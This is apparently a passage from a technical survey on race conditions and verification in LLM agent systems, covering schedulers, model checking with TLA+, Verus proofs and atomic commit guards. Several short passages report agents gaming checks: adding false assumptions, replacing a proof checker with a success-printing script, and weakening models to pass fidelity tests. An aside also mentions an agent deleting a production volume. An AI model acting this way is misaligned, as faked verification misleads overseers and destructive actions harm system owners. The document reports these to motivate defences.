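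The search can miss failures if its information about which steps are independent is wrong. For example, if a developer has labelled a tool as read-only when it changes a record, the search may discard the only ordering that fails. CHESS avoids relying on such labels by recording the order of operations on each lock or other shared object that threads use to coordinate, and skipping states it has already reached through an equivalent order.

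Data-race detectors look for a narrower class of fault than race conditions. A data race occurs when two threads access the same memory location, at least one of them writes to it, and no lock or other mechanism determines which goes first. A detector monitors an ordinary run, tracking which locks each thread holds and which operations must come before others. It reports two conflicting accesses when nothing fixes their order, even if the run gave the right answer. The test has to run both pieces of code, but it doesn't have to run them in the order that causes the failure. From Unum's description, the blackout fault was a data race.

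The double refund is not a data race, and a race detector would report nothing if the database locked each read and each write separately. Li and colleagues built Fray, a controlled scheduler for Java and related languages, to find faults that remain after developers have removed the data races. They ran it on 2,664 existing tests from three mature projects, Apache Kafka, Apache Lucene and Google Guava. Fray found 18 concurrency bugs, which could make 371 of those tests fail. The developers confirmed 16 and had fixed 12 by the time of publication. The projects already had tests that could expose these bugs, but had been running them without controlling the order in which threads ran.

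### Simulated clusters and broken networks

In a system spread over several machines, the order of events also depends on delayed messages, crashes and clocks that disagree. The developers of FoundationDB, a distributed database now owned by Apple, built a simulator for these conditions before they built the database. The simulator runs a whole cluster in a single-threaded process, with a simulated network, disks and clock. A random number generator decides when messages arrive and which machines fail. Starting the generator from the same number repeats the entire run, so a developer can study a rare failure repeatedly. The simulated clock can also skip idle periods, so hours of simulated operation take much less real time.

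This approach works only if everything that affects the order of events is inside the simulation. Early versions of FoundationDB relied on ZooKeeper, a separate program for coordinating machines. After fault injection exposed two bugs in ZooKeeper, the developers replaced it with their own code, which could run in the simulator. Antithesis, a company founded by former FoundationDB developers, avoids such rewriting by running a customer's existing software in a virtual machine that controls timing and randomness, so the whole machine behaves identically when a run is repeated.

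Jepsen, a project started by the engineer Kyle Kingsbury, tests databases on real clusters. Several client programs send requests at the same time while another program cuts network links, pauses machines or changes their clocks. Jepsen records when each request began and ended and what the client received. A checker then looks for an order of operations that could explain all the replies under the database's stated guarantees. If no such order exists, the database has violated those guarantees. The timing of real machines and networks varies between runs, so a failure may be hard to reproduce.

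In 2020 Jepsen found 21 problems in a development version of Redis-Raft, an extension that copies data between servers. Five of them lost updates the system had already confirmed. The same year Jepsen found that PostgreSQL 12.3 could violate serializability in the mode meant to guarantee it, even in normal operation on a single server. A developer who had chosen that mode to prevent conflicts such as a double refund would have had no warning. PostgreSQL's developers prepared a fix for the next minor release.

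Simulation still needs good test inputs and a good oracle. The developers of TigerBeetle, a database for financial transactions, test it extensively in a deterministic simulator. In 2025 Jepsen found that TigerBeetle could leave out results when a query combined several conditions. The simulator had run the database through a vast number of orderings without exposing this fault, which was not an ordering fault.

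### Scheduling tool calls

These techniques can be applied to agents if the tests schedule tool calls instead of instructions. The runtime already receives every call before a tool acts on it, so test software can hold the calls and release them in a chosen order. For each ordering, the software restores the database, releases the calls one by one, checks a rule such as "no order has two payments", and saves the ordering if the rule is broken.

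Rare orderings are easier to search for in agents because agents make far fewer tool calls than ordinary programs execute instructions. With two agents making ten calls each, PCT guarantees at least a 1 in 40 chance per run of finding a fault of depth 2. Burckhardt and colleagues counted 38.4 million steps in one test of the Mozilla browser. But treating a call as one step hides what happens inside it. A test that treated "apply the plan" as a single step would have missed the AWS fault, in which one enactor overtook another partway through. Developers need to split such tools into smaller steps or test them separately.

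The model's responses are the slowest part of a run. A refund run in which both copies pay needs at least six of them before both copies have marked the order. At 30 seconds per response, 35 such runs would take an hour and three-quarters. Developers can save time by using the recording methods described earlier to keep the model's requests fixed, then testing many orderings of the same calls.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, froze single decisions in this way to compare checks on an agent's actions. They collected 3,456 proposed actions from three small models, covering 16 operations such as restarting a job, deleting a file and granting a user access. In their database tests, a second program made a competing change in the check-to-use gap. For a method that reads a record and then writes to it, for example, the change came between the read and the write.

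Each harmful change also had a harmless counterpart. In one pair, an agent is about to put a tested copy of some data into use. The harmful change marks the copy as having failed validation, while the harmless one only updates an audit record. A good check should stop the action in the first case and allow it in the second. Replaying the same proposal each time means any difference in outcome comes from the check and not from the model's random sampling.

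As with other injected faults, testers have to confirm that a forced race occurred. If a database lock delayed the competing write for more than 250 milliseconds, the write timed out, and Zheng and colleagues recorded that the race had missed its window. In separate trials, they let competing writes arrive at random times. This approach measures retries and delays under more natural conditions but doesn't guarantee a conflict.

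Freezing a single proposal is sound because the competing change comes after the model has made its decision, so it cannot affect the request. Freezing a whole run is riskier because a different ordering can change what the model reads and therefore what it would do next. If one copy of the refund agent finishes before the other starts, a live model in the second copy would read "refunded" and stop, but a frozen script would still pay. The test would then report a fault that the real agent doesn't have.

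A frozen run can also miss failures because it leaves out what a live model might do after an unexpected result. The model might read another record, call a different tool or try again, and one of those steps may conflict with another agent. In Khan's support-ticket workload, whether stale generation occurred varied with the order in which the models requested their calls, even though the instructions were the same. One compromise is to replay the recording until a tool returns a different result, then let a live model continue. Developers would have to repeat that continuation several times to see how the model's choices vary.

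PCT's guarantee also weakens with a live model. It holds only if the scheduler could trigger the fault in every run by choosing the right order, but a live model may not make the necessary calls, and the scheduler controls only the order of the calls it does make. If the model makes the necessary calls in only half of its runs, and its choices are independent of the scheduler's, the guaranteed probability of triggering the double refund falls from 1/12 to 1/24.

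### Language models as fault finders

Language models can also help search for these faults in ordinary software. Pinto (2026), in *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases*, cites work by Jain and Purandare in which current models reliably detected data races and deadlocks when the whole program fit in the prompt. In a larger program, the relevant steps may be in different files, and a plausible explanation can still be wrong.

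*REINS* (Zhang, Pasareanu and Yang, 2026) addresses both problems by giving a language-model agent a controlled scheduler. The agent examines records of real runs and selected parts of the code, then suggests how two threads might conflict. It turns the suggestion into a short list of events that must occur in a certain order, sometimes with a condition on the program's state. The scheduler enforces these constraints and chooses everything else at random. If the expected failure doesn't appear, the agent learns whether the events occurred in the listed order and revises the list or the suggestion.

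One example comes from SpiderMonkey, the JavaScript engine in the Firefox browser. The engine keeps a list of loaded code blocks and a flag that shows whether the list is empty. One thread removes the last block but is delayed before it clears the flag. Meanwhile, another thread adds a block and sets the flag. The first thread then clears the flag, although the list is no longer empty. The engine therefore skips a safety check on the next invalid memory access, and the browser crashes. The plan that exposed this failure specified the order of four events and required the flag to be set just before the first thread cleared it.

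On the largest of three public benchmarks, REINS found 38 more bugs than the best existing method in the same time. It also found six previously unknown bugs in two real projects, three of which developers have confirmed. Each reported bug comes with a failing run that developers can repeat, so they do not have to trust the model's explanation. But REINS detects only crashes, hangs and failed assertions. It would miss a double refund if the run ended normally, unless a developer had added an assertion that counts payments.

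Finding the cause of a failure in a live system has proved harder. Pinto followed Anthropic's Claude Code as it worked on eight database incidents over ten days, in a system that sends marketing messages for a large technology company. Five of the incidents depended on concurrent activity, and in all five the agent's first diagnosis or fix was wrong. The code showed which interleavings were possible, but the agent could not see which one had occurred. Locks disappeared before it could inspect them, and it could not query the production database itself.

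In one incident, a change meant to speed up the system had lengthened the time between reading a batch of records and updating them. Another process deleted some of the records during that time, and the update failed. The agent first blamed an old, unrelated problem and started its investigation in the wrong environment. In another incident, two transactions had blocked each other, but the application's log cut off the report before the full cycle appeared. The complete report was in the database server's log, which the agent could not read. The agent added a retry instead of removing the cause, and the retry introduced a new bug.

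Lack of access to runtime information played a part in all five incidents and was the only limit in one. In the other four, the agent also made a reasoning error that it could have caught with the information available to it. For example, it tried six explanations for a slow system before it examined the setting that was causing the delay. The three incidents that did not involve concurrency required no extra access.

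Pinto's conclusion that access mattered more than reasoning is plausible, but eight incidents at one company are not enough to establish it. Pinto both worked on the incidents and classified them, and no second person checked the classification. An open-weight DeepSeek model handled about 79% of the model calls and Claude Opus about 17%, but Pinto did not record which model made which mistake. No one repeated an incident with better access or a stronger model.

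Pinto proposes a recorder that continuously saves lock waits and complete deadlock reports, and a test environment that replays production traffic. With both, an agent could see what had happened and try to reproduce it before changing the live system. In the incidents Pinto studied, the agent could often test a guess only by releasing a fix through a twelve-minute delivery process and waiting to see whether the failure returned.

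## Model checking the rules by which agents coordinate

Running a program under many chosen orderings can expose faults, but untried orderings may still produce others. Model checking can rule faults out, but only in a simplified model of the program. Engineers describe the system as a set of states and permitted steps, and a program called a model checker visits every state the system can reach by taking those steps in any order.

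### The refund agent as states and steps

A model of the double refund needs four variables: the next step of copy A, the next step of copy B, whether the order is marked "refunded", and the number of payments so far. At the start, both copies are about to read the order, which is unmarked, and no payments have been made. Each copy can take three steps.

| Step | Possible when | Effect |
|---|---|---|
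| Read | The copy is about to read | If the order has a mark, the copy stops. If not, the copy is about to pay. |
| Pay | The copy is about to pay | Payments rise by one, and the copy is about to mark. |
| Mark | The copy is about to mark | The order gets its mark, and the copy stops. |

The property to check is "never paid twice", or payments ≤ 1. The checker finds every state one step from the start, then every state two steps away, and so on. It tests the property in each new state and skips states it has already seen. The ten states within three steps of the start all pass. At the fourth step the checker reaches a state with two payments and prints the path that led there:

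1. A reads the order and finds no mark.
2. B reads the order and finds no mark.
3. A pays.
4. B pays.

Such a path is called a counterexample. The search moves outward one step at a time, so no counterexample is shorter than this one, and an engineer can see at once that both payments came before either mark.

This model has 17 reachable states, only slightly fewer than the 20 orderings counted earlier. The difference grows with the size of the model, because the checker merges orderings that lead to the same state. Two agents with ten calls each have 184,756 orderings, but if a state records only how far each agent has got, there are 11 × 11 = 121 states. But each additional variable multiplies the number of possible states, so a workable model leaves out most of the real system.

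The table is already close to TLA+, a language Leslie Lamport created for describing concurrent systems. A TLA+ specification gives the starting condition, the steps with their conditions and effects, and the properties that should hold. TLC, its standard checker, runs the search described above.

### Decisions as free choices

In this model, a copy that finds a mark always stops. A real language model might occasionally misread the result and pay anyway. Nobody can predict when this will happen, but the engineer only has to list the alternatives, "stop" and "pay", and let TLC follow both from every state. TLC then examines a decision that the language model makes once in a million runs as thoroughly as a common one. A tester would need about three million runs for a 95% chance of seeing the rare decision.

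If the shop runs its copies one at a time to remove the race, the property holds with the original steps. With the free choice added, TLC finds a five-step counterexample in which A reads, pays and marks, then B reads the mark and pays anyway. If the payment service itself refuses a second refund, the property holds whatever either copy chooses. Adding free choices therefore shows an engineer which safeguards depend on the language model's good behaviour.

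The check covers only the alternatives someone has listed. An engineer modelling the routine work at PocketOS would be unlikely to list "delete the production volume" among the agent's options. A free choice also has no probability, so the check cannot produce a failure rate.

### TraceFix, from task description to running agents

Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TraceFix*, applied this idea to teams of agents that share resources and send one another messages. A language model writes the team's rules as well as following them. The process has six stages:

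1. Claude Opus 4.6 reads a task description in ordinary language. It lists the agents, the locks and other resources they share, and the channels on which each may send messages, with the permitted message labels. Ordinary software checks the list for mistakes, such as a channel to an agent that does not exist.
2. Claude writes each agent's part as a short program in PlusCal, a notation that resembles ordinary code and that a translator turns into TLA+. An "either/or" in the program marks a free choice, such as whether a reviewer approves a draft or asks for changes.
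3. TLC looks for deadlocks, for two agents holding the same lock, and for locks still held or messages still unread when the agents finish.
4. If TLC finds a fault, Claude receives the counterexample and edits the PlusCal programs. Stages 3 and 4 repeat until TLC finds nothing.
5. The software copies each agent's program word for word into its prompt, along with the agent's channels and locks.
6. While the agents work, a monitor rejects any use of a channel, lock or label that is not on the list from stage 1.

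In one task, four researchers, a data analyst, a reviewer and an editor-in-chief produce a survey paper. TLC found a deadlock 97 steps into Claude's first version. The analyst answered one data request from each researcher and then stopped. When the reviewer told one researcher to revise, that researcher sent the analyst a second request, which went unread. The researcher waited for the analyst's figures, the reviewer waited for the researcher, and the editor waited for the reviewer. Claude changed the analyst's program to keep accepting requests until every researcher had finished. The reviewer's program had a similar fault and needed a second repair. TLC then explored 7.7 million states without finding a violation.

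Xia and colleagues wrote 48 tasks at three levels of difficulty. Claude's rules passed TLC at the first attempt in 30 (62.5%), including 14 of the 16 easy tasks but only 4 of the 16 hard ones. The other 18 passed after at most four repairs. All nine tasks that used locks but no messages passed the first time. Language models reliably reproduce the standard remedy for those tasks, which is to take locks in a fixed order. The first-attempt failures came from messages combined with retries, branches or long exchanges.

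The final pass rate of 100% should be interpreted with care, because simplifying a model can make it pass the checker. Five of the 29 repair attempts followed a search that had run out of time. These repairs lowered the limit on waiting messages or simplified how agents retried in the model, while the simulated tasks kept the full retry behaviour. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee then covers less than the intended task.

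### Why agents with verified rules still deadlock

Xia and colleagues tested whether verified rules help in practice by running all 48 tasks under four arrangements, with two models, three levels of injected faults and three repeats, for 3,456 runs. The table gives the results for the stronger model, gpt-5-mini, with 432 runs per arrangement. In a livelock, agents keep acting but make no progress.

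| Arrangement | Met every objective | Deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompts, with the monitor | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Rules in the prompts, without the monitor's checks | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| A mediator handles all locks and messages | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| A shared chat room and no rules | 29.3% | 32.6% |

The first two rows both use prompts derived from the verified rules, so the difference between them measures the monitor's contribution. A separate experiment measured the effect of verification by keeping the monitor and comparing verified with unverified rules on 15 tasks, in 270 runs. Deadlock or livelock occurred in 42 of 135 runs (31.1%) with unverified rules and in 19 of 135 (14.1%) with verified rules.

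In one of those tasks, the unverified rules allowed a deadlock. A developer agent could hold the code repository while waiting for the build server, while a second agent held the build server and waited for the repository. TLC found this circular wait, but nine live runs with those rules were too few to trigger the deadlock.

Some deadlocks can still occur under verified rules because the monitor checks each operation separately and ignores their order. Suppose an agent's program specifies taking lock 1 and then lock 2. If the language model tries to take lock 2 first, the monitor allows it because both locks are on the agent's list. Two agents that take the same locks in opposite orders can then block each other. TLC had ruled out this deadlock only for agents that follow their programs. Xia and colleagues had treated the choice between approving and revising as free but assumed that agents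 would follow the sequence of steps.

One suggestion is to track each agent's position in its program, which would let the monitor reject steps taken out of order. The mediator's results indicate that agents can be restricted too much. The mediator caused the fewest deadlocks, but its agents could not work around a tool that failed unexpectedly, and they met all their objectives in fewer than half of the runs.

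### Larger systems and missing properties

TLC's guarantee holds only for the sizes set in the model. TraceFix normally allowed three waiting messages per channel. When Xia and colleagues raised the limit to five and then seven on five tasks with many channels, four tasks showed no new fault, and the check of the fifth timed out at all three limits. Khan completed one check with two agents and three operations in 38 seconds. With three agents and six operations, TLC reached more than 150 million states in ten minutes without finishing.

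A fault found in a small model usually exists in larger versions too, because the extra agents can stay idle. But a small model can pass the check even when larger versions have faults. *TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a specification of MongoDB, a widely used database, that wrongly let one transaction read through two routers at different timestamps. Earlier model checking had missed the error because it used only one router.

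A mathematical proof can cover every size at once. Suppose the shop replaces the refund agent's first read with an atomic step that claims the order if nobody has claimed it yet, and stops the copy otherwise. Let *c* be 1 if someone has claimed the order and 0 if not, let *w* be the number of copies about to pay, and let *p* be the number of payments. Then

*p* + *w* = *c*

holds at the start, when all three are zero. A successful claim raises both *w* and *c* by one, a failed claim changes nothing, and a payment moves one unit from *w* to *p*. The equation therefore always holds. Since *c* is at most 1, so is *p*, whether the shop runs two copies or two thousand.

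A statement of this kind, true at the start and preserved by every step, is called an inductive invariant. The property *p* ≤ 1 is not inductive by itself, because it allows a state with one payment made and another copy about to pay. Finding a stronger statement that is inductive is usually the hard part of a proof.

The proof also doesn't show that the customer gets any money. If a copy claims the order and then crashes, *p* stays at zero and the property still holds. "Never paid twice" is a safety property, meaning that something bad never happens. Showing that every valid request eventually leads to a payment requires a separate check of a liveness property, which says that something good eventually happens. TraceFix checks no liveness properties, because some legitimate processes can go on forever, as when a reviewer keeps rejecting a draft. It also doesn't check the quality of the agents'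 work.

### Khan's machine-checked proofs

Khan used TLC to show that each of the four anomalies described earlier can occur, and used proofs to show where they cannot. Most of the proofs are in Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs. The developer annotates a function with a statement of what it must do, and Verus accepts the function only if an automatic solver can prove the statement for every possible input. Khan's main results consist of 274 such checks.

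Khan proved that each detector reports an anomaly exactly when the recorded history meets a formal definition, so under that definition it raises no false alarms and misses nothing. The definition for causal cascades is broader than the anomaly itself. An ordinary log does not record which operations relied on which, so the detector looks for values that no surviving operation wrote. It can also flag a harmless value that was there before logging began.

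Other proofs concern three runtimes that control access to shared data. Two never allow stale generation. The third guarantees this only if every operation writes something, because it does not check operations that only read. In a trial with support tickets, 3 of its 100 sessions contained the anomaly. Khan also proved that other designs prevent the remaining three anomalies. Khan has tested the designs for causal cascades and tool-effect reordering on output from live models, and each prevented its anomaly every time. The design for phantom tools has run only on artificial schedules.

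Further proofs link the abstract models of the three runtimes to their Rust code, which narrows but does not close the gap between model and running system. Khan still has to trust Verus, its solver and its standard library, along with two assumptions about how the program represents text and three unproved statements about the lock that keeps threads from interfering with each other.

Khan's framework also assumes that generation is deterministic, so a language model always gives the same output for the same input. Ordinary sampling violates this assumption, but a runtime can enforce it by saving each response and reusing it on replay. According to Khan, the theorems hold even without the assumption. They apply to recorded histories and do not restrict the values that agents write, much as TraceFix leaves the outcome of a decision open.

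A detector's report that an agent read an out-of-date value does not show that the value made a difference, because the agent might have written the same thing after reading the current one. Nor does a clean run show that the same prompt will give a clean run next time. Khan measured how often the out-of-date value made a difference. In a controlled task, a model assigned one of three priorities to a ticket, and replacing the old value with the current one changed the priority in 150 of 200 cases. In the working agents described earlier, the share ranged from none to all, depending on the agent's job.

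### The falling cost of specifications and proofs

Specialists used to spend months writing a TLA+ specification of a real system. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives the job to coding agents, which read a program's source code, write the model and the properties, run TLC and try to reproduce every violation in the real program. On 48 open-source systems, this process found 249 bugs, 207 of them new. The median system took 3.7 hours and $57. Developers have so far confirmed 68 of the 89 bugs reported to them. One was a deadlock that had been present for at least five years in a library of GCC, a widely used compiler.

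Specula also tests how closely the model matches the program by recording real runs and checking that the model permits them. Agents sometimes passed this check by making the model so permissive that it allowed behavior the program could never produce. Specula therefore also checks the model against the known rules of the protocol, which exposes many such shortcuts. The method still needs a strong language model. On five of the systems, it found 62 bugs with Claude Opus 4.8, ten with Sonnet 4.6 and none with Haiku 4.5.

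Proofs are becoming cheaper too. In *TLAPS-Bench*, Cheng and colleagues gave agents 70 properties from 12 specifications and asked for complete proofs, including the inductive invariants. GPT-6.1 Sol proved 31 of them (44%) in at least one of three attempts, at a total cost of $329. It proved, for example, that the coordination software in the etcd database never has two leaders in the same term of office. It proved none of the properties of ZooKeeper, another coordination system, though GPT-6 Astra proved two. The benchmark drops tasks once they become easy, so the 44% success rate understates how well these models do on the full range of specifications.

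Some agents cheated. One added a false assumption, from which any theorem follows. Another replaced the proof checker with a script that printed a success message. The benchmark's software blocks such tricks by locking the specification and rechecking each proof in a clean environment. Proofs suit this treatment because a trusted program can check them even if their author is untrustworthy.

### Choosing the right property

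No comparable program can check that a property is the right one. TLAPS-Bench supplies the properties. Specula's agents propose their own, and had to revise them for 36 of the 48 systems. For a well-known protocol, agents tend to assume the textbook rules even where developers have deliberately departed from them. MongoDB, for example, can be configured to confirm a change once most servers hold it in memory, before any has saved it to disk. The textbook rule requires saving first. Specula found the departure in the project's revision history and wrote a weaker rule to match.

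AI can therefore help recover a property when the developers left evidence of what they wanted. Specula's agents cited code or comments for 87% of their properties, but code shows what a system does, which may differ from what its owners need. Cheng and colleagues do not guarantee that Specula captures every property a system should have.

Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, show how a specification can look excellent and be useless. A typical specification of a function has a precondition *P*, which selects the inputs it covers, and a postcondition *Q*, which the output must satisfy:

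for every input *x* with *P*(*x*), the output *y* must satisfy *Q*(*x*, *y*).

They constructed a specification whose *Q* scored perfectly on tests but whose *P* accepted none of the inputs that the program had to handle. Any program would satisfy this specification on those inputs, because it requires nothing there. They built the example to show what the tests can miss, so it does not show how often AI makes this mistake. But *AfterVibe* (2026) cites work by Misu and colleagues in which specifications accepted by a verifier often had the wrong meaning.

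According to *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), as agents get better at writing code and proofs, the bottleneck becomes turning informal intent into the right specification. It runs the specification on concrete examples, which catches errors that a language model judge can miss. For the shop, one example could be a customer who returns two items from the same order in different weeks. The rule "one refund per order" would reject the second refund, and the engineers would discover their mistake before anyone tried to prove the rule.

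## Checking an action at the moment it takes effect

After engineers choose the right rule, software has to enforce it while the agent works. A correct rule can still fail if the software applies it too early.

### Why an earlier check leaves a gap

The refund agent already checks the order before it pays. The shop could tell the model to check twice, or have the runtime read the order again just before sending the payment. Either change would shorten the check-to-use gap, but however many checks the shop adds, reading and paying would still be separate steps, and another copy of the agent could pay between the last check and the payment.

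Zheng and colleagues used ShiftGuard (September 2026), their test system for replaying frozen agent decisions, to measure how much a late check helps. The check read a database record, compared it with the required conditions and then wrote to the record without rereading it. When up to 16 other programs made changes at random times, at most 0.2% of attempts ended in an unsafe write. Without a check, the rate reached 66.0% in one of the busiest settings.

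In a separate test, the researchers forced each change into the gap between the check and the write. Harmful changes made up 45.5% of these trials (1,600 of 3,520), and the same share of attempts ended in an unsafe write with or without the check, so the check stopped none of them. A late check is a fair defence against accidents, but not against an attacker who can time a change to fall in that gap.

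A commit guard removes the gap by making the check part of the write, so that both happen in one atomic step.

### Claiming the order before paying

Databases offer four main ways to join a check to a write.

| Remedy | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lock | A program locks the record before reading it, and others wait until it has finished writing | Waiting takes time, and two programs can block each other |
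| Version check | Each change raises the record's version number, and a write succeeds only if the number is still the one the agent read | Harmless changes also block the write |
| Condition in the write | The write states the facts it depends on and does nothing if they no longer hold | It covers only the conditions that someone wrote down |
| Serializable transaction | The database guarantees that a group of reads and writes has the same result as some one-at-a-time order, and cancels a transaction if necessary | The program has to retry, and anything the agent read before the transaction began is unprotected |

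A condition in the write is enough to build the atomic claim from the earlier proof. Before paying, the runtime sends the database one command:

`UPDATE orders SET refund = 'claimed' WHERE id = 1001 AND refund = 'none'`

The database returns the number of records it changed. If the number is 1, this copy has claimed the order and may pay. If it is 0, another copy has already claimed the order and the runtime refuses the payment. When two copies send the command at the same moment, the database makes one wait for the other and then tests the condition again, so only one can succeed. The model's response time no longer matters, because the claim stays in the database while the model works.

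The original design marked the order after paying, which left the whole payment inside the gap. A crash between claiming and paying still leaves the customer without money, and an order with two returned items needs a separate claim for each. The claim protects only payments that go through it, so the shop should build it into the payment tool, where the model cannot skip it. A clerk who issues refunds from the payment company's website would still bypass it.

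### Harmful and harmless changes in ShiftGuard

A fair test of a guard must count the good actions it stops as well as the bad ones it lets through, because a guard that blocked every write would be safe but useless. Each of ShiftGuard's sixteen operations has a list of declared conditions. For example, an agent may promote a snapshot only if the snapshot has passed validation, nobody has promoted it yet, policy allows the promotion and the data is intact.

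Each harmful change, such as a failed validation, had a harmless counterpart, such as an update to an audit field in the same record. Some harmless changes only added a note to a separate database table. Zheng and colleagues ran every operation on PostgreSQL, and a separate program judged the lasting effects. The table shows the results when they forced changes into the gap.

| Check | Unsafe writes, share of all trials | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Median time |
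|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 0.22 ms |
| Separate check just before the write | 45.5% | 0% | 0.30 ms |
| Block if anything in the database has changed | 0% | 100% | 0.13 ms |
| Version check on the record | 0% | 80% | 0.10 ms |
| Condition in the write | 0% | 0% | 0.19 ms |
| Lock on the record | 0% | 0% | 0.52 ms |
| Serializable transaction | 0% | 0% | 0.68 ms |

The 80% figure depends on the mix of changes in the test. Of the 1,600 harmless changes, 1,280 touched the record itself, and the version check blocked the action in all of those cases. A version check would cause far fewer needless stops in a system where people rarely edit a record for trivial reasons. In the random-timing tests, with 16 other programs active and 70% of their changes harmless, agents safely completed 77.8% of attempts when the write included a condition and 33.5% when they used a version check.

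The scripted trials always proposed the correct action. When Zheng and colleagues replayed the proposals from real models, the ranking stayed the same.

### Version numbers that a model copies

The replay exposed a weakness in one kind of version check. The software needs the number of the version the agent read. The model can include that number in the tool call, or the runtime can record it when it delivers the result of the read.

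When the model supplied the version number, 4.9% of decisions ended in an unsafe write, compared with none when the runtime supplied it. Suppose the agent reads version 17 of a record, and a failed validation then produces version 18. If the model mistakenly writes 18 in its request, the numbers match and the write goes through, although the agent never saw the failure. Phi-4-mini, a small model, gave a wrong number in 43.7% of its proposals, and 14.7% of its decisions led to unsafe writes. The Qwen and Gemma models usually copied the number correctly, and their unsafe-write rates were at most 1.1%. Larger models may copy more reliably, but developers have no reason to depend on that, because the runtime already has the number.

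*S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) extends this idea to everything an agent has fetched. Its software logs each agent's requests for shared data and rejects an agent's attempt to save its work if any of that data has since changed. For example, if two agents write code for one database design and a third agent changes the design, the first two have to read it again and revise their work. In a stress test with 427,308 rejected saves, no save based on outdated data got through. The databases PostgreSQL and Redis did equally well.

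The log can protect only the reads it records. In Khan's main workload, only 26.1% of the items agents relied on in a step had a matching request in that step, because agents often use information from earlier in the prompt. Keeping the log for the whole session raises coverage, but Khan's cautious estimate is still below 70%.

### Hazards outside the declared conditions

The perfect score for conditions in the write applies only to conditions that someone had declared. Zheng and colleagues also tested five hazards that the lists left out:

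- another record starts to depend on a file that the agent is about to delete
- an approval expires before the agent grants access
- someone promotes a newer snapshot
- another process starts replacing the same credential
- the computing quota runs out before the agent adds capacity

The condition check missed all five changes in every trial. The version check caught three, because they altered the record the agent was about to write. It missed the new dependency and the exhausted quota, which were in other tables. A version check therefore gives some protection against hazards nobody thought of, but it also causes more needless stops.

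Adding the missing condition is not always enough. Zheng and colleagues changed the delete command to look first for dependent records in the other table. This worked if the dependency was already in place. But if another program was still adding it, the database evaluated the condition against an older snapshot, and all 100 deletions wrongly went ahead. The problem disappeared when both programs had to lock the file's record before doing anything else. The lock added about 0.2 milliseconds to a deletion but required changing the other program too.

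*Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) reports a similar limit. It tested a check at the moment of action that allowed all 700 harmless cases but also permitted invalid effects on 25% of a suite of attacks, because those attacks broke conditions that the check did not represent.

A blocked agent may also try again. Zheng and colleagues gave four small models different explanations after blocking an action that was no longer safe. The models repeated the unsafe request after 48.2% of blocks when they were told only that the version had changed and were shown a possibly outdated copy of the record. The rate fell to 26.6% when they were shown the current record instead, to 5.2% when the message also said that a required condition had failed, and to 1.6% when it named the condition. Clear messages reduce unsafe requests, but the guard still has to block the rest.

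*From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (2026) proposes a middle course for longer tasks. When evidence behind a pending action changes, the software checks whether the conditions that justified the action still hold. If they do, the action proceeds, and the target system must apply it atomically.

### Transactions that last minutes

All these guards are fast because the database starts work only after the model has responded. Each protects only a single write, which isn't always enough. In the canary case, the image was still current when the agent copied it, so any check on that write would have passed. Preventing such faults requires the agents' whole tasks to be serializable.

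Lyu and colleagues compared the two classical methods of concurrency control. In two-phase locking, an agent takes a shared lock on everything it reads and an exclusive lock on everything it writes, and keeps the locks until its task ends. In optimistic concurrency control, agents work without locks and hold their writes in a private buffer. When an agent finishes, the software checks whether anything the agent read has changed. If so, the software discards the agent's work and the agent starts again.

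Both methods suit database transactions that take milliseconds. An agent's task can take minutes, and agents read widely, for example by listing every program on a cluster. With locks, other agents wait for minutes, and two agents that have read the same records can each block the other from writing. With optimistic control, a single conflict can waste all of an agent's work so far. An agent repairing a live cluster also can't keep its changes in a buffer, because it has to see their effects before deciding what to do next. *Position* makes the same criticism of both methods and calls for new ones that allow for slow models, perhaps by interrupting a model while it's still generating.

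### CoAgent's protocol

Lyu and colleagues built CoAgent on the idea that a language model, unlike a conventional transaction, can judge whether a conflict matters and repair its own work. For two agents, the protocol works as follows:

1. Before they start, the software decides which agent counts as first. The final result must match what would have happened if the first agent had finished before the second began.
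2. Each tool declares what it reads and writes. Before changing anything, it saves the information needed to undo the change.
3. When an agent reads something, the software returns the value that fits the chosen order. The second agent sees the first agent's writes, but the first agent doesn't see the second's.
4. Writes take effect immediately. If the first agent writes to something that the second has already changed, the software restores the proper order. It usually does this by undoing the second agent's change, applying the first agent's and then reapplying the second's.
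5. If the first agent changes something that the second has read, the software adds a notice to the second agent's prompt. The model decides whether the change affects its plan and redoes only the steps that depended on the old value.
6. If the second agent wants to do something that nobody can undo, such as making a payment, it has to wait until the first agent has finished.

The fixed order prevents an endless exchange of corrections. Suppose *x* and *y* both start at 8. The first agent has to set *x* to half of *y*, and the second has to set *y* to half of *x*. If each agent received notices of the other's changes, every correction would trigger another, and the values would keep halving. In CoAgent, notices go only from the first agent to the second. The first sets *x* to 4, the second sets *y* to 2, and both stop.

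If two copies of the refund agent were running, the second copy's payment would wait until the first copy had finished. By then, the second copy's prompt would contain a notice that the order had been refunded, and its model should cancel the payment. But the model could misjudge the notice and pay anyway, so the shop would still need the atomic claim.

### Results on ten contended workloads

Lyu and colleagues ran each of their ten conflicting pairs of tasks ten times under each method. Half the pairs involved office work and half repairing a live cluster. The agents used DeepSeek v4 flash, a low-cost model. The table compares each method with running the two agents one after the other.

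| Method | Speed (serial = 1) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | about 1.5 | 13% of trials gave a valid result |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04 | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Optimistic control | 0.93 | 0.95 restarts per trial, with 1.83 times the tokens |
| CoAgent | 1.4 | Correctness within 5% of serial, with 1.15 times the tokens |

On the canary task, the serial run took 50.2 seconds, locking 53.1 and optimistic control 63.7. CoAgent took 32.8 seconds because, after the notice arrived, the canary agent corrected the image and kept the rest of its work.

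In 5 of CoAgent's 100 trials, the agent received a notice and misjudged whether it mattered. Lyu and colleagues prove that the protocol gives a serializable result, but they assume that models judge every notice correctly and that tools access only what they declare. They expect stronger models to make fewer mistakes, which is plausible but untested here. A 5% error rate might be tolerable for calendar entries that someone can correct, but it is far too high for payments. The comparison also somewhat favours CoAgent because every pair was designed to conflict, which is when locks and restarts are least efficient.

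### Why Khan found lower costs

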